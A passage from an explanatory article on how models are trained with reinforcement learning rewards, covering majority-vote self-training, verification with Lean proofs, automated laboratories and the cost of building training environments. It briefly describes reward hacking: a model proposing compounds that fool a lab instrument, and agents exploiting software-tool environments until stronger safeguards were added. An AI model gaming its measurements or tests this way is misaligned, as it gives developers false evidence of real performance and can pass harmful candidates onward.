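A model can also be trained on its own answers. It attempts a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This can work even when the most common answer is wrong, because many of the rewards are still right. Suppose the true answer is 15, three of eight attempts give 12, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The three are wrongly rewarded, but the other five correctly get nothing, so five of the eight rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

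This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen the problems before. Longer training on larger sets went badly. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The model had become more confident in its mistakes, and taking more votes from it could not reveal them.

A little outside checking helps a lot. When researchers rewarded the majority answer only if it also had a Lean proof, one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers. For questions that Lean can't express, developers have to get some answers from people. In one study, getting them for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose at random.

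### Experiments run by machines

An automated laboratory would reduce the cost of experiments. If a robot can mix a compound and measure whether it blocks a protein, the model that proposed the compound gets a physical measurement rather than another model's opinion. The model can then propose another compound, and the laboratory can repeat the test on fresh samples.

But a compound that blocks a protein in a dish may not prevent heart attacks. It might fail to reach the heart, or it might damage the liver. Such a laboratory could reduce the number of bad candidates that reach patients, but it can't replace the trial with 6,700 people in each group. A model rewarded only for the measurement might also learn to propose compounds that interfere with the instrument, for example by glowing at the wavelength it reads. A second test based on a different principle would catch some of these.

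### Building more environments

Companies are also building more environments for tasks that a computer can check. In February 2026, Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) treats this as a sign of where the industry is heading. Rane's estimate is one supplier's account of its own business, so it doesn't show how much AI training has changed overall.

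To teach a model to use banking websites, developers have to build a copy that responds to almost every step a customer might take. The copy can record whether the model paid the right bill, but not whether the customer should have taken out a loan. According to Rane, training in such environments carries over only partly to new situations, and it needs much more computing power than earlier methods because each attempt takes so many calculations. He also sees AI companies diverging in the tasks they choose to train on, with some concentrating on code and others on business or consumer uses.

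Checking the environments adds more work. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro spent about 33 minutes on each task, even though the tasks already had tests, and they still missed some weak tests. But repairs can help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of agents using software tools in which stronger safeguards reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks.
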